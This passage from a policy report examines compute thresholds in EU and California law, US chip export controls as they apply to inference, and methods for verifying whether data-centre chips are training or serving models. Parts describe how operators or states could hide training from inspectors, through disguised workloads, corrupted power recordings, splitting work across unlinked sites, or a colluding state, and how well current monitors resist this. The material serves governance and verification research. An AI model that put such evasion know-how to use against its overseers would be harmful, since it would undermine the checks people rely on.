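By the earlier estimate, a task at this level takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so five million tasks take about 10^25 FLOP. None of this compute counts if customers only read the answers. But if the company also uses the answers as private training data for its next model, the EU rules appear to count all of it, so that model would start at the threshold.

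### A model pushed over by reinforcement learning

A company might pre-train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then use the same amount for reinforcement learning, much as xAI did on a larger scale with Grok 4. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed California's threshold, and pre-training alone would exceed the EU's.

This result depends on counting the attempts. If generating them took 80% of the reinforcement-learning compute, and a regulator counted only the updates to the weights, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25 and California's law would not cover the model.

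The rules work less well when a second company does the reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the first company used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the first company did not cross the threshold itself, and the second would not normally count as the provider because it used only 31% of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative and bases it on whether the modification changes the model significantly, so a case like this could be decided differently.

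California's definition of a frontier developer has a similar gap. It covers anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to meet the threshold. If one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company appears to be a frontier developer.

Distillation falls even further below the one-third rule's threshold. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.4 × 10^23. When DeepSeek trained a model of that size on R1's solutions, each pass through the solutions took roughly 1/800 of that third.

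### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds only as an initial filter, and other defenders take a similar view. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues see thresholds as a practical tool that regulators should combine with capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari considers Erben and colleagues' defence of the EU threshold the most technically detailed. They explain how to define, measure and update the threshold, but their framework covers only training, and they treat inference-side enforcement as an open problem.

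The Commission defends its use of training compute in much the same way. It calls compute an imperfect proxy but keeps it because providers can estimate it fairly easily and because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of data. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, and requires it to do so where necessary.

False alarms are easier to correct than misses under a compute threshold. A provider whose harmless model is above the threshold has a strong incentive to bring evidence to the Commission, but a provider whose dangerous model is below it does not. That second provider may not know what the model can do when a customer uses 10,000 times more compute on a task than the provider ever tried.

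Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy way to catch those models. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times the inference compute is worth about 25 times the training compute. To catch every model that could match a 10^25 FLOP model by using 100 times the inference compute, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. For 10,000 times the inference compute, it would have to lower the threshold to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, so the threshold would no longer pick out a few models for closer study.

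Testing a selection of models below the threshold looks more practical. AISI's cybersecurity runs cost around $10 each on average at 50 million tokens, so a regulator could afford to test the strongest models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, using large token budgets. The Commission could act on the results by designating a model, while California would have to change its law first.

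## How export controls came to cover chips used for inference

An export control applies to a chip regardless of the size of the model trained or run on it. It can therefore affect people who run a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is too little compute for SB 53 to apply and normally too little to trigger the AI Act's heaviest duties. How much the control restricts inference depends on which chip properties it is based on and whether it covers renting chips as well as buying them. The United States changed its rules on both points between 2023 and late 2026.

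### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A chip can process all the tokens in a prompt together because they are available from the start. It fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so its processing speed is the limit. When the chip generates a response, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch every weight again for every token. The limit is then usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory.

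US export rules measure processing speed by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion such operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368.

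Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations. To write a token for a single user, the chip must also read all 70 gigabytes (GB) of weights.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
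| Shortest time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Shortest time to write a 1,000-token answer | 21 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The H100 processes the prompt almost seven times as fast as the H20, but the H20 generates the answer about 20% faster. When the H100 generates an answer for one user, it takes 21 milliseconds per token to fetch the weights and less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

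Companies avoid this waste by serving many users at once. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for one token of every user's answer. Arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. With 295 users, the H100 could generate about 14,000 tokens a second in total, and the H20 about 2,100. The H100 is therefore much better for a busy chatbot with short conversations.

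Long texts narrow the gap between the H20 and the H100 again. A chip stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. In a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, these results take up about 1.6 GB for 10,000 tokens at one byte per number, and the chip must read them each time it writes another token for that user. Each extra user with a conversation that long adds about half a millisecond per token on either chip. On the H100, nearly all of that time goes to reading memory, so its faster processors hardly help. The H20 also has room for 15 such conversations alongside the model's weights, while the H100 has room for six, although operators can get around this limit by spreading a model over several chips.

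Reasoning models and agents produce this kind of long text, so the H20's disadvantage is smallest on the tasks that use the most compute. But this depends on the model's design. DeepSeek, for example, builds models that store far less per token, which makes processing speed matter more.

Training resembles reading a prompt, because the chip processes many known tokens at once. Training also requires fast connections between chips. A training run that takes 10,000 H100s a month would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in the same time.

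### The H20 and the 2023 limits

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, dropped the test for connection speed. It set new limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Lower TPP limits of 2,400 and 1,600 applied to chips above certain densities.

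Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below 3.2, the level at which the lower TPP limit of 1,600 would have applied. None of the limits applied to memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore cut the processing speed to 15% of the H100's, keep the fast connections and use faster memory.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese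 authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The dispute over the reversal was largely about inference. Members of the administration pointed out that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Former officials and security specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the H20 was better than the H100 at inference, the source of recent gains in reasoning models. By the figures above, the H20 was better for long answers and for chips serving few users, but not for long prompts or for crowded services with short conversations. The administration's description of the H20 as a weak chip was accurate mainly for training.

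### A limit on memory bandwidth

The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 15 January, makes a chip's chances of a licence depend partly on its memory bandwidth. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

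The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same processors as the H100 but more memory and a higher memory bandwidth, at 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

The H200 has 6.7 times the processing speed of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that switched from the H20 to the H200 would gain a great deal for training and for reading prompts, but much less for writing long answers. By adding a bandwidth limit, BIS acknowledged that TPP alone does not fully measure a chip's usefulness, but it set both limits high enough to allow a chip that does all three tasks well.

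The case-by-case review has conditions. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and the exports may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. Buyers must screen their own customers, and applicants must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A data centre that receives the chips must control whom it rents them to, and the rule expressly includes renting for "AI model training and inference". These conditions limit who may use the chips, but not how long an approved buyer may run its own models on them.

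A company in Shenzhen could apply for H200s under the new policy, but if it wanted them for a site in Singapore, BIS would still presume a refusal. The presumption depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that such companies need a licence in any country, after exporters asked whether the requirement was still in force.

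The administration had approved some sales of the H200 to China, but Nvidia is no longer shipping the chip there, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### Training barred, inference allowed

Limits on individual chips do not restrict how many a buyer can collect, or what a company in one country can do with chips in another. The Biden administration tried to address both in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

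The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and could double it through an agreement with the US government. Each buyer in these countries could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the quota.

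Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad could apply for approval as "validated end users", which let them import chips without a licence for each shipment. In exchange, they accepted rules on security and on where they put their chips. Approved companies from the United States or its closest allies could place no more than 25% of their total TPP outside that group of countries. In August 2026, the copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile still included this limit.

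The approval conditions also barred approved data centres in some places from training certain advanced models, but did not prohibit giving customers access to such models for inference. This is the clearest example of a training-only control in US export law. It fits the control on weights, because a company that trains a frontier model abroad creates the weights there, while a customer who sends questions to a finished model receives only text.

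The quota alone would not have prevented frontier training in a country. If one company had gathered all 50,000 H100s in a single cluster and run them at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, it could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The training clause would have prevented this in approved data centres. The same chips could instead have run the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on about 430,000 tasks a day at 10,000 times the usual compute, and the clause would not have restricted that use.

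The quotas did restrict inference indirectly, because they counted chips regardless of use. A country that used its whole quota to run chatbots would have had no chips left for training, and vice versa. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* described the aim as reducing the risks from the spread of both the most advanced models and the largest clusters.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS published new guidance at the same time, and in announcing it warned against letting American chips be used for training or inference of Chinese models. The licensing warning in its detailed policy statement was narrower and applied to training but not inference. A licence may be needed, it said, when a supplier knows that a model being trained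 for customers from China or another embargoed country is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could meanwhile rent chips they were not allowed to buy. This was legal because BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully import H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing, provided the data centre was not Chinese-owned.

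By 2026 remote access to chips had become a major source of computing power for China. ABC News cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that it could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping these rentals in August, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

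The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

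The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the total can be in one data centre or spread across "linked" ones, which operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. The requirement also applies after the original sale. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence if it later offers more than 12 million TPP of them to a Chinese customer. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

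A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

As a result, the United States now places more restrictions on running models and fewer on sending trained models abroad. A developer no longer faces a special export control when it sends the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a data centre abroad. This has little immediate effect because BIS had not enforced that control.

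Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 advice have reason to object and can do so during the 60-day comment period.

### Whether the rule exempts inference

The rule has no general exemption for inference. The licence requirement depends on the amount of computing power and on who gets it. If Moonshot rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand solely to answer its customers' questions, the data centre needs a licence, just as it would if Moonshot trained a model there. The stated purpose in the rule's summary is to make it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models, but the explanation that follows refers to computing power for "training or running" such models.

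The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts only one use, commercial recommender systems, which pick products for an online shop or videos for a social network. Companies both train and run these systems, so the exemption depends on the application rather than on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Only for this exemption would an official need to know what the chips are doing. For everything else, the seller has to find out who owns the customer and count the chips.

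It is harder to tell whether the rule covers access to finished models. Suppose an American company runs its own model in Singapore and sells the answers to a firm in Shanghai. The company might be providing computing power "to or for" a Chinese firm, and the rule covers both direct and indirect access. But the Shanghai firm controls no chips and cannot choose what runs on them. According to Wiley's alert, BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it, and the new rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it. A chatbot is closer to such hosted software than to a rented cluster.

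The rule's stated concern is with companies that use the chips to train or run models themselves, and its summary does not mention customers who buy only a model's answers. Ordinary sales of answers probably fall outside the rule, but sales to a customer that reserves a large block of capacity for its own use may not. Companies can use the comment period to ask BIS for a written clarification, which would settle the question. It is less urgent for the leading American developers, which already refuse to serve China, than for cloud companies that host openly published models.

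If an American cloud company downloads the published weights of a Chinese model and runs them for customers in Europe, no Chinese company receives any computing power. The rule does not appear to cover this, so a Chinese developer that publishes its weights can still reach foreign users through other companies' chips.

### What fits below the threshold

A customer with 758 H100s could train a model using 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, assuming the chips run at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a year, and one of 10^26 FLOP more than ten years. The threshold therefore prevents customers from training frontier models on any single rented cluster without a licence.

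A threshold of this size is much less strict on intensive inference. The same 758 chips could run the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on about 6,500 tasks a day, each with 10,000 times the usual compute. If Ord's exchange rate held that far, the model would do each task about as well as a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take at least 60 years to train on those chips. Companies with ordinary workloads may need far more chips to handle millions of easy requests, so the threshold could affect them differently.

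Measuring by TPP adds to the difference. A total of 12 million TPP could consist of 758 H100s or about 5,070 H20s, and the H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth. The H20s might not count at all, because the licence requirement applies to chips that meet the definition of advanced, and Nvidia built the H20 to fall below it. Unlike the January rule, the November threshold has no limit on memory bandwidth.

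Counting linked data centres together also works better against training than against inference. A customer who splits a large training run between several sites will normally need the kind of links the rule describes, but inference can do without them. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies and sent each a fifth of its questions, the sites would not obviously be linked. A cloud company that spreads one customer's traffic over its own sites would find it harder to argue that they are not linked, because the definition includes balancing workloads.

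Export controls also do not apply to chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Smuggling undermines controls on both training and inference. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s, some 1,400 times the threshold. The evidence they publish is indirect. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, mostly because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrived through other countries. Some of those servers are ordinary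 ones that need no licence, but the average prices of shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contain AI chips.

### Effects on Chinese developers so far

The rule had been in force for just over two weeks at the start of December 2026, and existing rentals can continue until February. But Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans.

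Chinese companies have mostly described the damage to their training. ABC News reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone now had less advanced compute and that the training schedule for Tencent's next models would probably suffer. According to The Business Times, Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company expect that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

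These are forecasts, and both companies were also dealing with American developers' new safeguards against distillation. Z.ai has partly worked around the shortage. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

Some developers already train on Chinese chips. China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to 정 (2026), *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a Korean news report that draws on China's state-run Global Times. The delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat 2.0 model in June on 50,000 domestic chips. Supply is still short. The founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said lack of compute was the biggest constraint on its M4 model and rated the result 50 out of 100.

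The November rule could also tighten that supply by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* quotes industry insiders who say short-term disruption is possible, depending on how strictly the United States enforces the rule and how much Chinese factories can make.

There is less evidence about inference. Alibaba, whose AI cloud and computing revenue had grown 53% in a year to about $9 billion a quarter, warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. Customers who rent computing power in those centres may train or run models, and Alibaba did not distinguish between the two uses in its warning. Much of the demand for Alibaba's AI services is inside China, where the rule on overseas data centres has no direct effect on chips already installed.

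SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That would reverse the earlier pattern of renting foreign chips mainly for training. The move makes sense if developers can collect enough chips for one large cluster in China and spread inference across foreign data centres in blocks of fewer than 758 H100s. Larger blocks would need a licence for either use, and BIS has not yet shown how readily it will grant one for inference alone. The same summary reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule.

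## Telling training from inference inside a data centre

Before granting a licence for inference alone, BIS would need a way to check that the licensed chips were not also training models. Any rule that treats the two uses differently has this problem. Under the 2025 draft treaty, monitors would start by working out what a data centre's chips were doing, and the training clause in the AI Diffusion Rule could have worked only if someone had noticed a forbidden run. An inspector who mistakes training for inference lets a forbidden run go ahead, while the opposite mistake may interrupt a service that a hospital depends on.

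Most research on telling training from inference starts from Shavit's 2023 scheme, which dealt with training. The scheme uses saved snapshots of a model's weights, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as "training transcripts". An inspector can re-run a stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it leaves no such record and inspectors need other evidence.

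### What the two look like from outside

The chips in a large pre-training run work in step, alternating between computing and exchanging corrections to the weights. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe how power use at the electricity meter rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. A chatbot's users send their questions at random times, so its power use varies without a regular cycle.

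Training is also detectable on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the clearest sign is the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights at the end of a training step. They expect the chip to draw less current during the update because it is mostly waiting for memory. Inference has no such step. Training also needs memory for the corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves, and it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, which uses more energy.

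Whoever runs the building can see other differences. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, a frontier training run at the time used tens of thousands of chips, kept them about equally busy throughout, and exchanged little data with the internet. Such runs usually last for months. A chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, and its load varies with their habits.

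### Measured accuracy

Nvidia's chips report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second from nine types of chip during about 1,400 jobs. Their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. When they disguised training in ways that were new to the program, it caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest cases. The method assumes that the readings have not been tampered with, but the operator controls the software they pass through. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that would still be useful if inspectors trusted neither the chip nor the computer around it.

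A sensor that the inspector owns avoids much of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cable of a single H200 and used a program to sort five-second recordings into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The program was right 97% of the time on language models that had not been used to develop it.

Both of those methods learn from examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests recording permitted work instead, such as a particular model running on 128 H100s, and checking later activity against the recording. A few popular models probably account for most inference, so a short list of recordings might cover most of it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200 running a small model. Kimpson's program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows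 that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The recording has to be complete and accurate. When Kimpson left out the chip's idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip later sat idle, so an inspector would know something was wrong. A corrupted recording is worse because it can make the program miss training without raising an alarm.

If each of 10,000 chips in a data centre raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a big training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. But nobody has tried this on a big cluster, and none of these experiments linked more than eight chips.

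A meter on the whole building is simpler to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that one taking two readings a second would detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day per building. These figures come from simulated power use because they had no measurements from a real data centre. The method detects a steady rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. In small-scale tests, however, an operator needed roughly two to nearly four times the compute to hide from the meter and still train a model equally well.

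*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high when each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. These results are good enough for an inspector to use in deciding where to look, but an alarm alone is weak evidence of a violation.

### Where reinforcement learning blurs the signals

All these signals depend on chips that update weights together. But in reinforcement learning, as with INTELLECT-2, most of the compute may go into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. An inspector could classify every chip correctly and still not realise that most of them were helping to train a model.

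Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp recorded any reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't cover it. Reinforcement learning should still leave some clues. The chips that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time, while a released chatbot's weights usually stay the same for weeks or months. The text these chips generate also goes to the training chips rather than to customers. An inspector has to follow data through the network to use either clue, and a power meter can't do that.

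Synthetic data is even harder to classify, because whether a model's answer becomes training material depends on what someone does with it afterwards, perhaps months later and on another continent. The EU settles the legal classification by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data as training compute, but an inspector watching the chips would see only inference.

### What inspectors could rely on

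Cloud companies already know which chips a customer rents and for how long, because they charge for them, and they commonly track power use and network traffic to keep the service running. Billing records are very hard for a customer to falsify, and they set an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done. Someone who rented 1,000 H100s for a month could not have performed more than about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even at top speed with 8-bit numbers, so the bill alone rules out a training run of 10^25 FLOP on those chips in that month. But the same bill is consistent with any amount of inference up to that limit, and by design the cloud company normally can't see the customer's code or data.

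Inspectors can check what the chips did by asking the operator to declare its work and then repeating some of it themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach, which is Shavit's, to inference. The operator records prompts, answers and the model used. Inspectors pick prompts at random, run the same model on secured chips and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

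The comparison works only if an honest operator's answers can be reproduced. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think fairly simple measures would remove all of them, such as saving the starting value of the random-number generator and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. Reinforcement learning also rules out one of the best safeguards against faked training records, which requires the operator to use its data in a random order that inspectors can check. That is impossible when the model generates the data as it learns.

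Re-running samples shows that the declared work is genuine, but it cannot show that the operator declared everything. For that, Baker and colleagues propose adding up the declared work and comparing it with the time the chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for a day, or 240,000 chip-hours, and declares 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of inference. If the chips normally reach 20% of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the declared inference accounts for about 180,000 chip-hours. The remaining quarter could be hidden training, and a quarter of the chips, 2,500 H100s, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. But the chips may simply have run at 15% utilisation, in which case the declared inference accounts for all the chip-hours. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to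 around 90% depending on the work, and inference limited by memory access is near the lower end. Baker and colleagues propose using power readings to reduce this uncertainty, but they list modelling the relationship between power and utilisation as an open problem.

Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips, without having to work out what the chips were doing. They would divide a data centre into small groups of chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, one set of corrections for a model the size of INTELLECT-2 would take about 50 seconds. Pre-training often needs a new set every few seconds, so it would become much slower. A 10,000-token answer, at about 40 kilobytes, would cross almost instantly.

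The groups cannot be very small, though, because the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fill the memory of 38 H100s. A group of 40 could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but it would take about two years. The limit would also have to be much stricter than the one in the 2022 US export rules, which did not stop DeepSeek from training R1's base model on H800s. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would make the limit even less effective, and it would hardly affect the generation of attempts for reinforcement learning.

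### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't expect inspectors to rely on any single method. They divide the job into four tasks: checking that declared work really happened, checking that it followed the rules, looking for undeclared work in known data centres, and looking for hidden data centres. They then describe six layers, each of which could in principle do all four:

- security features built into the AI chips
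- network taps that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and similar signals, combined with re-running samples
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Built-in features would give the most complete view of a chip's work, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of such features. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres, but much of the equipment and analysis still has to be developed. The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready. Large AI projects employ hundreds of staff, any of whom might report a violation, but nobody knows how well such reporting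 would work against a government that picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until much more research is done. The 2026 results are progress on the sensor layer, but they help little with reinforcement learning and don't help inspectors find data centres they don't know about.

The right mix of methods depends on who might cheat. Under a domestic law, a cloud company usually has no reason to help a customer hide a training run, so its records are very useful. Under a treaty between rivals, the company and its government may work together to hide one, so inspectors would need their own equipment.

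### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari examined this difference across 20 mechanisms for governing inference, of which six monitor it, seven verify the results of that monitoring, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using research papers and product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. When sources disagreed, the rating followed the less optimistic one.

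Fifteen of the 20 got the top rating, which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Providers count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens, and record which account sent it and which region handled it. They can also cap a customer's usage or suspend a deployment. A provider could use these records to distinguish five billion tokens spent on one problem from ten million short chats, which a FLOP count can't do. This would work only if the requests came from one account and the provider could tell that they belonged together.

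The top rating means only that the technology exists. Ansari separately assessed whether a regulator could trust what it reports, for actors at three levels of capability and in four roles, from the developer of a model to its users. Many of the mechanisms work against an ordinary customer, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. This is unsurprising, since most of the 15 are records and switches that belong to whoever runs the model.

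The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74, or 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones. The second rater considered both disputed mechanisms one step less ready, and both are among the 15, so that total is somewhat uncertain. The check covered only readiness, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's own assessment. However, Baker and colleagues independently reached doubts about today's technical layers that are consistent with Ansari's assessment.

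Ansari gives the lowest rating to monitoring the energy used by each inference request, because no provider offers it. The sensor experiments measured whole chips, which is easier and is enough to look for training.

### Spreading inference over many sites

Ord expects a shift towards inference to weaken customer checks and chip export controls, as well as the monitoring of the largest data centres, because inference is easy to divide between sites and more companies could supply the computing power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also describes training as harder to move than inference, but notes that inference has to stay near its users to answer them quickly. That constrains a chatbot much more than an agent that works for days, whose user will not notice an extra tenth of a second.

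Spreading the chips across many sites can make each site harder to notice, but somebody still has to obtain the same number of chips and pay to run them. The earlier example of a million tasks a day, each using 10,000 times the usual compute, required about 116,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each they would draw about 160 megawatts, and at $3 an hour each they would cost over $8 million a day, or about $3 billion a year. If they were divided equally among 100 sites, each site would still have 1,160 chips and draw 1.6 megawatts. With 1,000 sites, each would have 116 chips, and an inspector could easily overlook any one of them.

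Baker and colleagues therefore count scattered chips as one large cluster if a single organisation controls them, and would track chips from the factory onwards instead of only watching buildings. For a service of this size, Ord's point is a reason to follow chips and payments more closely. His point is harder to answer when a customer rents from many cloud companies, because each company sees only its own share. The companies would have to pool their records, and someone would need permission to see them all.

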